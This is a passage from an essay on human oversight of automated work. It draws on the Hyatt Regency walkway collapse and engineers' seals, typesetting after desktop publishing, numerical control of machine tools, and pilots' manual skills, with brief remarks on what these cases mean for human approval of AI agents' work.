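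In the original design, each supporting rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on the rods. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

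Suppose each walkway puts a load P on the rods at one point of support. The change then had this effect:

| | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the rod at the roof | 2P | 2P |
| Load on the fourth-floor connection | P | 2P |

The change was like two people hanging from a rope and the lower one letting go to hold the upper one's ankles instead. The rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands now carry twice as much. The load on the upper rods likewise stayed the same, which may help explain why the change looked harmless.

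According to Bernhardt, the building code required the fourth-floor connection to carry 40,700 pounds. The connection as built failed in tests at 18,600 pounds, and the load on the night of the dance was about 21,300 pounds, little more than half the code requirement. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight. The original design for the connection was also too weak. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) put its strength at about 60 percent of the code requirement, though it would have held the people who were there that night.

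Several people had a chance to notice the problem. The structural drawings had the seal of Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm G.C.E., on them, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. According to the case study *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, G.C.E. received 42 of the fabricator's detailed drawings in February 1979, including the ones with the new rods, and returned them ten days later with its stamp of approval. The contractor and the architect also stamped them.

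The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the firm checked the drawings it stamped. A technician checking the drawings asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections, but nobody made it. When an architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations.

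The engineers then got a second chance when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole area. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended bridges and "found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel.

Duncan and Gillum were not nominal supervisors in the usual sense. They had the drawings and the training to do the calculation, and they could have refused the change. Construction started before the design was complete, time was short, and Bernhardt suspects that the engineers were overloaded. But that is a poor excuse for the failure of the second check, which the owner had paid for separately. A technician came closest to preventing the collapse, but had no power to stop anything.

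The state licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found Duncan guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". It found Gillum grossly negligent too, because he had sealed a structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. The board revoked both engineers' certificates and the firm's, and the Court of Appeals upheld the decision. The engineers had argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but the court answered that no custom could relieve an engineer of responsibility for a project under his seal. Bernhardt reports that a grand jury found no evidence of a crime by the designers, while victims and their families received more than $100 million in damages.

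### What engineering bodies say about AI

Professional bodies have mostly responded to AI by restating this duty. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI cannot replace the judgment of a licensed engineer and cannot be held accountable. *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), from ACEC, the trade association of engineering companies, is less strict. It suggests that firms "will likely want to include" some human editing, such as independent review by the person in responsible charge. NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, adopted a position on responsible use of AI in August 2025, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). In March 2026 a council of specialty certification boards adopted a policy that stresses transparency, accountability and verifiability, according to Missouri S&T's *Engineering certification board adopts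 AI and ethics policies* (2026).

NSPE's ethics board considered a hypothetical case in which Engineer A, whose mentor has just retired, uses AI to write a report on groundwater contamination and to draft plans for changes to the site. Engineer A checks the report thoroughly against professional journals but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client then finds that the plans contain wrong dimensions and lack safety features required by local rules.

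The board accepted that Engineer A had kept direction and control of the report, but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out technical citations. It judged Engineer A's handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had sealed them without keeping responsible charge. The board said an engineer should treat AI somewhat like an intern, by setting constraints beforehand, challenging its recommendations and understanding the result before accepting it. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI, but favored doing so when AI plays a large part.

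The ruling is in some tension with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing a document after somebody else has prepared it is not enough. Yet the report passed largely because Engineer A had carefully reviewed an AI's draft. The ruling makes sense if supplying the data and refining the prompts count as directing the work, but then Engineer A could be said to have directed the plans too, and the two differed only in how carefully Engineer A reviewed them.

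North Carolina's board set the most demanding test in July 2025. An engineer who uses AI must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", should not use AI for work outside their existing competence, and has to keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks. The engineers who redesigned Sleipner A by hand would have passed this test. The rule is aimed at deskilling as well as carelessness, since an engineer who has forgotten how to do the work may no longer seal it. But it requires only the ability to reproduce a result, and Duncan had the ability to calculate the strength of the connection but didn't do so.

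It is also unclear where the next generation will acquire this ability. According to HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research*, the ACEC Research Institute's study of AI risks at engineering firms, *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), concludes that AI does not reduce the engineer's responsibility and that firms must rethink how engineers develop judgment. AI tools helped with the study's own analysis and drafting. A note states that the conclusions reflect the author's independent judgment, but readers have to take this on trust, much as the owner of the Hyatt took a similar assurance.

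### Examination or blame

The Hyatt judgment gives some support to the view that the law demands real examination. The court held that the engineers could be disciplined as soon as their defective design went into the building, even if it never collapsed. In practice, the board filed its complaint only after the walkways collapsed and killed 114 people. They had been open for about a year, with every approval in order.

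The Supreme Court of Missouri later took a narrower view of the seal in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008). An architect named McInnis had drawn plans for a warehouse and office, and refused to seal them until the client paid him another $17,000. The client hired Bird, an engineer, who revised the plans, did structural and drainage calculations, and sealed every page. The licensing board suspended Bird for three years because he had not supervised McInnis's work. The court reversed the decision, writing that the statute "only allocates personal responsibility" and does not require a sealed plan to be the original work of the engineer or of supervised subordinates.

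This was a sensible result, since Bird had done real work on the plans and nobody claimed that they were substandard. But it means that in Missouri an engineer can lawfully seal a design that another licensed professional largely drew. The judges were not considering machines, but by their reasoning an AI would presumably count as an unlicensed drafter, whose work an engineer has to supervise directly.

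Cases like these don't show how often engineers examine what they seal, because disciplinary records contain only the failures that came to light, through a collapse or, as with Bird, a complaint. To measure the catch rate, the share of bad outputs that a reviewer stops, someone would have to plant known errors in drawings and count how many the engineers found. Until then, a client can learn from a seal who is responsible for a design, and can reasonably hope that the threat of losing a license made that person careful. North Carolina's record-keeping rule could give clients more assurance, because an investigator who found no calculations in the file could act before a structure collapsed.

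The seal gives engineers a power that few others who approve a machine's work have. An employer that needs sealed plans can't simply overrule an engineer who refuses to seal them, but it can look for another engineer, as McInnis's client did.

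## Typesetters after desktop publishing

Desktop publishing is the use of an ordinary computer to lay out pages for print. It moved typesetters' work to the people who used to send it to them, much as CAD did with drafters' work. But about three in five American drafting jobs survive, while typesetting has almost disappeared as an occupation. People still decide how a page should look, so a technology can eliminate an occupation without eliminating the human judgment it involved.

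### What a compositor decided

A compositor, or typesetter, turned a writer's manuscript into lines and pages of type. Much of the skill was in filling lines. Newspaper columns usually have straight edges on both sides, so the spaces between words must stretch or shrink to make every line as wide as the column.

Suppose a column is 150 points wide (a point is about 1/72 of an inch) and a normal space is 3 points. Five words take up 112 points, and the next word, "newspaper", does not fit. If the compositor ends the line before "newspaper", four spaces have to fill the remaining 38 points, so each is 9.5 points wide. If the compositor splits the word after "news-", which takes up 23 points, five spaces fill the remaining 15 points and keep their normal width.

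Hyphens also cause problems. Several in a row look untidy, and a reader who sees "leg-" at the end of a line does not expect "legends". Compositors also had to know typefaces and sizes, fit the columns around headlines and advertisements, and correct mistakes. Helen Zalph, a printer at the New York *Daily News*, said that printers "really had to know what they were doing" to produce professional work (*They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, 1981 interview, History Matters).

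### From hot metal to the desktop

From the 1880s, newspapers set most of their text on the Linotype. The operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine lined up brass molds and cast a line of type in hot metal. The operator still chose where each line ended, and had to recast the line to correct a single letter. APWU (2003), in a history of the printers' union, credits the machine with creating jobs, because faster typesetting let newspapers add pages.

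The second step was phototypesetting, which formed letters on photographic paper instead of in metal. Computers could now decide where to end lines and hyphenate words. *The New York Times* ran 160 Linotypes until July 1978, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The anthropologist Eve Hochwald visited its composing room that month for the research behind *Cold Type* (1988). The printers had taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, but they still proofread with a dictionary and pasted paper columns onto the pages by hand. Arranging a page took a good eye and individual judgment, and Hochwald expected the next generation of software to reduce it to a keystroke.

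In the mid-1980s, the Apple Macintosh and programs such as PageMaker let designers see a page on screen much as it would look in print. James Bessen, an economist who had written desktop publishing software, explains the effect in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Designers used to draw a page, send it to typesetters, mark changes on what came back and return it. Once they could make the changes on screen, it made sense for them to set the type as well.

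### Where the judgment went

Designers and editors took over most decisions about individual pages. Designers gained three of the four conditions of control, because they could see the page (sight), change it themselves (power) and try again before it went to press (time). Many of them lacked the fourth, the compositor's knowledge.

Newspapers made a similar trade when reporters began typing their stories into a computer. The reporter's keystrokes became the type, so operators no longer retyped each story. This eliminated the errors they made in retyping, but also their chance to notice the reporter's errors.

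Programmers wrote many of the smaller decisions, such as where to end a line, into software. The computer scientist Donald Knuth took up this problem after he saw the proofs for a new edition of one of his books in 1977. Compositors had set the first edition in hot metal, but the publisher had since switched to phototypesetting, and Knuth disliked the new pages so much that he wrote his own typesetting program, TeX. It gives each line a score for how badly its spaces are stretched:

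*badness = 100 × (s / t)³*

Here s is how far the spaces have to stretch, and t is how far the designer is content to let them. If t is 1.5 points for each space, the line with 9.5-point spaces scores about 8,100, because each space has to stretch by 6.5 points. The line that ends in "news-" scores zero, although TeX adds a separate penalty for the hyphen. TeX compares different ways of dividing the whole paragraph into lines and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. A Linotype operator could not do this, because the machine had already cast the earlier lines.

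TeX's formula captures part of what a good compositor knew, and the software applies that part better than the compositor did. But most designers did not use TeX. The popular desktop programs of the 1980s filled one line at a time, and designers did not get a method like Knuth's until Adobe released InDesign in 1999. For about fifteen years, many pages were set without a compositor or good software. Even now, most people who lay out a page never look at the settings that control its hyphens and spaces.

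There is little evidence of how much quality suffered. In Auras' *Who Cares About Craft*, a designer argues that it has declined over three decades, as software let untrained people approximate the skills of typesetters and other specialists. This is one professional's opinion, and the designer also blames stock art, free fonts and online printers. The designer's complaint that "almost no one seems to care" may be more informative, because customers who missed the typesetter's judgment could have kept paying for it, and few did.

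Some decisions went to people with no design training. In a short comparison with AI, the software developer Simon Willison recalls that designers routinely made flyers, menus and wedding invitations until desktop publishing let unskilled people make them (Willison, 2023). An ugly menu does little harm, and the restaurant's owner can see how it looks. Customers' indifference to quality would be more dangerous with software, because its worst faults may not show until something goes wrong.

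### Fewer typesetters, more designers

Writing for WhatTheyThink, a printing trade publication, Joe Webb compared American employment figures. Prepress is the work done between finishing a manuscript or design and printing it, including typesetting and platemaking.

| Workers | 1987 | About 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepress trade shops | 70,000 | 25,000 |
| Graphic design firms | 52,000 | 73,000 |
| Freelance graphic designers | 4,000 | 90,000 |

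Prepress shops lost almost two-thirds of their workers, while the number of people in graphic design nearly tripled, mostly through freelancing. The comparison is rough because graphic design did not have its own industry code in 1987 and the prepress figures include people who never set type. Webb thought that most of the remaining prepress workers had hardly any sense of what typography had been.

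Bessen's study helps explain why the number of typesetters fell as the number of designers grew. He found that since 1980, employment had grown faster in American occupations that used computers more, but more slowly in those where other workers in the same industry used computers. By this account, typesetters lost their work to designers with computers. Someone who asked only whether a computer could do a typesetter's whole job would have missed that threat.

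Bessen (2015) reports that the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates. He blames schools and employers for not keeping up with changing tools, which left designers to teach themselves. Hochwald found that computerized production at newspapers had created some skilled technical jobs but more dead-end clerical ones. She followed Braverman in treating the printers as a case of deskilling, which seems right for the people who lost a craft and for many who got the clerical jobs.

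Bessen recalls in Boston University's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* (2020) that many typesetters learned to use computers and became desktop publishers. He gives no figure, and the new occupation has since shrunk too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 32,000 desktop publishers in 2006 and predicted the same number for 2016 in an early edition of *Desktop Publishers*, a chapter of its career handbook. By May 2020 the BLS counted 7,090, excluding the self-employed. The current edition of *Desktop Publishers* puts the total at 4,600 in 2025, including the self-employed, and projects 4,000 in 2035, a fall of 14 percent.

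The bureau had identified the cause in its first forecast, when it noted that people in other occupations were learning to do desktop publishing as part of their regular jobs. It underestimated how far this would go. In the current edition, it gives much the same reason for the decline and names graphic designers, web designers and editors as the people who now do the work.

More people still work in related jobs. In May 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 29,990 prepress technicians, who turn what designers and clients submit into pages ready for printing. They still proof the text and images, but the design is largely settled by the time they receive it.

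### Setting type to throw it away

American printers had one of the strongest unions in the country, the International Typographical Union, which resisted the loss of work for most of a century. One of its methods was the reproduction rule. Around 1900, advertisers began sending newspapers molds of finished advertisements. A newspaper could pour metal into a mold and print the advertisement without paying anyone to set the type. The union responded with contracts that required its members to set the same advertisement again.

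Printers used the word "bogus" for type that they set, proofread, corrected and assembled for printing, then threw away, as TIME's *The Bogus Battle* describes. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), they melted the metal down immediately.

Newspaper publishers argued that this violated a 1947 law against "featherbedding", which forbade unions to demand pay for work that nobody performed. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the union in *American Newspaper Pub. Assn. v. Labor Board* (1953). It reasoned that the printers did set the type, and that the law left employers and unions to bargain over whether such work was worth paying for. Justice Douglas dissented, calling the work "wholly useless" because it added nothing to the newspaper.

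Douglas was right about the newspaper, but the rule was useful to the union because it preserved hours of paid work and removed much of the saving that had made the molds attractive to publishers.

The printers who set bogus were in the opposite position from a nominal supervisor. They had the skill, did the job and checked it properly, but nothing depended on the result. In both cases, a rule requiring someone to do a job does not ensure that they affect what the public receives.

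### Jobs for life

In the early 1960s, the union's New York branch could still keep out machines it disliked. It began a strike in December 1962 that stopped seven newspapers for 114 days. History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*, which reprints parts of a *Vanity Fair* article by Scott Sherman, blames the strike for the closure of four of the seven. In 1965, the publishers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation. Later in the decade, the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the branch's leader, Bertram Powers, demanded half of the savings in wages, and the paper gave up the computer.

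The strike threat weakened as the machines improved. In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice and went to a trade show to see the latest phototypesetting equipment. A salesman told him it was good enough to make unionized printers irrelevant. The following May, the printers struck the *Daily News* and discovered that the paper could produce two million copies a day without them. Zalph recalled that members of other unions crossed the picket line and that some did the printers' work.

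The publishers still had a reason to negotiate, since they had signed away the right to automate and a dispute with the printers could be expensive. On July 29, 1974, the two sides agreed that the newspapers could automate as they pleased and would in return guarantee the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. The contract ran for eleven years, but Zalph understood the guarantee to last as long as a printer wanted to work.

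The members voted by dropping white or black marbles, and approved the agreement by 1,009 to 41, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. It was a good bargain for them, because they received an income until retirement in exchange for a veto that the *Daily News* had just shown to be much weaker than before. Much of the harm fell on younger printers, who had no vote and could not enter the trade because the newspapers, with their composing rooms already full, stopped hiring.

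By 1981 Zalph's composing room had half as many printers as when the new system arrived, and they were doing almost double the work or more. She acknowledged there was "not a need for the numbers". Hochwald also found too many men for the work that remained. The men told her they used to discuss almost anything in the composing room, but the conversation had turned to petty squabbles since the hiring freeze.

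The printers' contract still gave them exclusive rights to some tasks, including proofreading and correction. In the days of hot metal they had enforced such rights easily, because anyone could see an outsider touch the type, and the printers chased the offender off the floor. But a reporter with a terminal could call up a story and correct it without any printer knowing, so the printers' authority over corrections meant little in practice.

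The agreement has much to recommend it as a way of looking after people whose skills a machine has made redundant. It also misled nobody, since no reader took the presence of printers whose jobs were guaranteed as evidence that the newspaper was accurate. A law that kept human approvers in place after the real decisions about an AI agent's work had moved elsewhere might protect jobs similarly, but customers and regulators would probably mistake those approvals for evidence that the work was sound.

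The International Typographical Union had one chance to represent the workers who now made the judgments its printers had once made. In 1976 it began planning a merger with the Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and many other newspaper employees. Hochwald thought a combined union might have recovered some of the bargaining strength that both had lost to computerized production. After several postponements, the printers' executive board rejected the merger in 1981, and their union dissolved five years later. As of Sherman's 2012 article, the *Times* still employed one printer under the 1974 guarantee.

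## Machinists after numerical control

Numerical control means running a metal-cutting machine from a written program instead of by hand. The program was at first stored as holes in a tape and later as a computer file. New York's printers bargained over machines that others had already designed, but in metalworking, engineers of the late 1940s had two ways to automate the same machines, and one would have left much more to the worker. The history of that choice helps to separate the machines' effect on workers' control from that of their employers.

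### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to the shape and size shown on a drawing. Machinists traditionally guided the cutter with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. They also chose the speed (how fast the tool or the metal turns) and the feed (how fast the cutter moves through the metal).

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller companies developed record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then replayed the tape to make more parts. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble calls record-playback a multiplier of skill, because the knowledge on the tape was still the machinist's.

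Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at MIT demonstrated the first machine three years later. A programmer works from the drawing, so nobody has to cut a first part by hand. The programmer works out the path the cutter must follow and breaks it into hundreds or thousands of instructions. The instructions for drilling one hole might be to move the drill to a point 80 millimeters from the left edge and 40 from the bottom, lower it 12 millimeters at a set feed rate, and lift it out.

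### Why numerical control won

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office. Machinists had long set their own pace, often working more slowly than they could, to protect their piece rates or make the work last. Soon after machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history, the company started its automation project and kept it secret. Parsons took care not to tell the union in his plant either.

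Noble's best evidence comes from people who worked on the machines. Someone who had watched a demonstration of record-playback told its developers, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had helped develop both systems at General Electric said that numerical control gave management control of the process and asked, "why shouldn't we have it?"

The Air Force backed numerical control for other reasons. It wanted oddly shaped parts for fast aircraft, and programs that any contractor's factory could run. It spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. In 1955, when the only complete machine was in MIT's laboratory, it agreed to pay for more than 100 of them in contractors' factories. It also promoted APT, a programming language that could direct a cutter along five axes but needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers.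 Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages, but their senior managers imposed APT to keep Air Force contracts. Noble thinks this kept numerical control out of reach of most small shops.

Noble concedes much of the technical case against him. Record-playback could copy only shapes that a machinist or a tracing device could cut, and neither could cut some of the parts the Air Force needed. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on the custom guides and holders that shops used to position the metal and the cutter. *The politics of programming*, a later retelling of Noble's story, goes too far when it says that numerical control was declared the winner before any competition began, because record-playback could not make the most difficult aircraft parts.

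Noble is more persuasive about simpler parts. General Electric's magnetic-tape control, the most popular system of the 1950s and 1960s, could still record a machinist's movements. Early sales literature offered this as an option, but later manuals stopped mentioning it, even though the equipment could still do it. A technical limit therefore cannot explain the omission. Weak demand could, and demand was probably weak partly because some buyers wanted control. But a few remarks, some of them recalled decades later, cannot show how many buyers would otherwise have chosen record-playback.

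B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the numerical-control business, raised a different objection in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner argued that small shops making parts to order had adopted the technology because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The letter also estimated that these small shops had 90 percent of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book on the subject, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the equipment. Kuttner's figure was probably much too high, but Fallows's numbers still leave about 40 percent in smaller plants, where Air Force money and the labor troubles of large companies explain less of the technology's adoption.

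### When the program was wrong

Programs for numerically controlled machines contained errors, rough castings varied and metal sprang back when the operator released the clamps. The operator therefore had to do more than load the metal, press start and unload the finished part, which was all the job required in theory.

Cutters also wear down. Suppose a program for a rectangular pocket assumes a cutter 20 millimeters wide, but the cutter has worn to 19.9. Its center follows the same path, so it leaves 0.05 millimeters too much metal on each wall and the pocket comes out 0.1 millimeters too narrow. The operator has to measure the part and enter a correction that moves the path outward. Record-playback would have had the same problem, since a recording also repeats the same path when the cutter is worn.

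Noble describes operators who learned to read the tape so they could see what the machine was about to do and catch a programming error before it ruined the work. The machines also had override controls that let operators change the programmed speed and feed, for example to slow a cut that was going badly. Operators therefore partly kept three of the four conditions of control (sight, power and time), although the planning had moved from the shop floor to the office.

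Operators used the same controls to set their own pace. Noble found the feed dials in many shops set uniformly at 70 or 80 percent, which some people called the "70 percent syndrome". A dial at 70 percent ran the machine at 70 percent of the programmed speed, so a cut programmed to take three and a half minutes took five. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent of the speed they wanted, so that a dial at 70 percent still gave them 91 percent of it.

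Other managers locked the override controls, which kept operators from working slowly but also from correcting bad cuts. This got the managers into serious trouble, because operators needed the controls to produce acceptable parts.

Many companies that had put unskilled people on the new machines soon reversed the decision because a crash could wreck expensive equipment. Some assigned their most skilled machinists to them and paid a premium, but kept the job's low official grade. Noble criticizes Braverman for tending to assume that managers got what they intended.

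Machinists still lost a good deal. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, sent researchers to an aircraft manufacturer in 1983. According to OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, operators there kept the critical control over speeds and feeds, while programmers made many of the other decisions. Operators had to stay alert but had so little to do that they found it hard to stay engaged. They complained of boredom and of company courses that did not cover their particular machines. One compared this to putting the pilot of a DC-3, a propeller airliner of the 1930s, into a 747 and telling him to ask the person in the next seat how it worked. These operators had real power to intervene, but were not sure they knew enough about their machines to do so well.

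### Who wrote the programs

In the mid-1970s manufacturers began linking a computer to each machine's controls, so that someone at the machine could write or edit a program. For simple parts, there was no longer much technical reason to keep programming in a separate office.

OTA's researchers also visited seven small metalworking shops in Connecticut, with between 10 and 200 employees. The owners had bought the machines partly to depend less on skilled machinists. One recalled spending "half my life on my hands and knees" begging workers to stay. These owners had centralized control, and their most skilled machinists disliked the new machines unless they were involved in programming. But at least one shop had begun to let operators write programs, and others were trying changes such as giving machinists more say in editing or a turn in the programming department. OTA concluded that the technology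 did not require any particular way of organizing the work. It had picked shops with unusually many of these machines for their size, so its visits are better evidence of what was possible than of what was normal.

Maryellen Kelley, a management researcher, had a much broader sample. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) presents her analysis of a national survey from 1986 and 1987. Production managers answered for a random sample of plants in 21 manufacturing industries, drawn separately by size so that large and small plants were both represented. Kelley wanted to know what distinguished the plants that let blue-collar workers program from those that did not. She used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant, and tested four groups of factors:

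1. The technology and the market for the plant's products.
2. The plant's internal labor market, such as its rules for pay and promotion.
3. The institutions that govern relations between managers and workers.
4. The size and complexity of the organization.

Small plants owned by small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program, whatever the plants' technical and economic circumstances, so technology and the market alone did not determine who programmed. This finding counts against the view that good jobs are found mainly in large companies. It also supports part of Kuttner's argument, since Kuttner had small shops in mind.

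Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, found that white-collar and blue-collar workers in many plants shared control of programmable machines. The general trend fit neither Taylor's strict separation of planning from doing nor full control by workers. However, her survey relied on managers, who may know who is supposed to write a program better than they know who changes it during the night shift.

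The question did not arise in much of the industry. In 1988, Kelley and her colleagues reported that more than half of over 1,300 American metalworking plants had no computer-controlled machinery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged*.

In *Human Touch*, from the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering, an expert named Lynch gives a rough estimate that machinists write the programs at the machine in 60 percent of shops that do have such machines. These are mostly shops that make a few parts at a time, where a separate programmer could not keep up and machines would stand idle. The estimate counts a business with two machines the same as a factory with two hundred, so the share of all machinists who program could be much lower.

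Employers who kept machinists away from programming may have made their plants less efficient. In another study, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming and each worker ran more machines. Unionized plants were also significantly more efficient than non-union ones. Well-run plants may be more willing to trust their machinists, so this does not prove that operator programming caused the efficiency. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that employers had to keep machinists out of programming to run efficient plants.

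### The same machines in Lynn and Kongsberg

Noble compared General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two factories used the same types of computer-controlled machines, had roughly the same number of employees, and made similar products, including aircraft parts.

At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and the controls were often locked. If a program failed on the second or third shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

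At Kongsberg, the operators had all learned to program and routinely edited programs. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed operations, and sometimes restructured the whole program. When an operator had finished a batch and was satisfied with the result, the machine produced a corrected tape, which went into the factory's library once a programmer had approved it. Noble asked one programmer whether he minded this tampering with his work. The programmer replied that "the operator knows best", because the operator has to make the part.

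Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway. Its metalworkers' union was powerful, and in 1971 the national union had hired the government's computing center to study the new technology. The factory's workers had a "data shop steward", a union representative whose job was to examine every new system before management installed it. OTA reports that from 1977 Norwegian law also gave workers advance notice of technological changes and a part in decisions about their own jobs.

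Two factories are too few to show how common either arrangement was, and Noble clearly preferred one of them. But Kongsberg alone is enough to refute the claim that using these machines required taking programming away from operators.

Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why their operators did not write the simpler programs. They first said that operators could not choose feeds and speeds, and then that operators could not understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that operators already chose feeds and speeds on ordinary machines and could often be seen reading the tapes. One of the managers then smiled and admitted that they did not want operators to write programs.

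Another American plant let its operators work without foremen or a time clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale improved and the scrap rate fell, but management ended the experiment after a few years. The company said extending it to other areas would cost too much in bonuses. A union official said the company was losing control of its workforce.

Practice also seems to have differed between countries. Colombari, Geuna and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kelley and Noble, write that German companies were more likely to combine the jobs of programmer and operator, while American companies typically separated the two. They give no figures for this, so it adds only a little to the Norwegian evidence.

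The design of the machine affected how much control machinists kept. Noble cites a 1968 study of British plants in which machinists kept both their pay scale and control of the whole process only where they used record-playback or another system they could set up at the machine. Early numerical control required someone to work out the cutter's path in advance, and for complex aircraft parts that person needed mathematics and a large computer. Even at Kongsberg, programmers did most of that work. For simpler parts on the later machines, employers could choose who wrote the program, who could change it and whether to lock the controls. Workers with a strong union or a supportive law could influence those choices.

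Machinists in many American shops kept their power to intervene largely because the machines were unreliable. Managers could not risk locking the controls while parts kept coming out wrong, but a more reliable machine would remove that obstacle. The operators at Kongsberg had firmer control because it came from their training and their union's agreements rather than the machine's faults. This difference matters for AI agents because users can already let agents run without approval, and each improvement in reliability makes that more tempting.

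## Pilots after the autopilot

An airliner's autopilot is far more reliable than early numerically controlled machine tools were, and pilots are still allowed to switch it off, a power that some managers took from machinists by locking the controls. Pilots' weak point is skill, because those who rarely fly by hand may suddenly have to do so when something has already gone wrong.

### The ironies of automation

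In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why reliable machines cause this problem. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

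Taking over from a machine requires practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, the skilled operator becomes a novice again. Yet operators usually have to step in only when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

Taking over also requires knowledge, which people acquire through use and recall more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn as much. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have time to do this.

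Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

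Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or else having them practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. The argument assumes only a reliable machine and a person ready to take over, so it could apply to AI agents too. But it doesn't show how much skill people lose, or which skills they lose first.

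### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots were all volunteers and averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different parts of the automation switched off. A copilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

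The 16 pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, though only two said they at least sometimes practiced with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. On the arrival without either, the pilots missed 7 of 48 speed targets by more than 10 knots, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot on. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they had lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of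 this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Failed instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
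| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, and 14 of the 16 did so at the first warning. But half of them triggered the warning at least four times before sorting out the problem, and one triggered it 13 times. Pilots who had practiced with confusing instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

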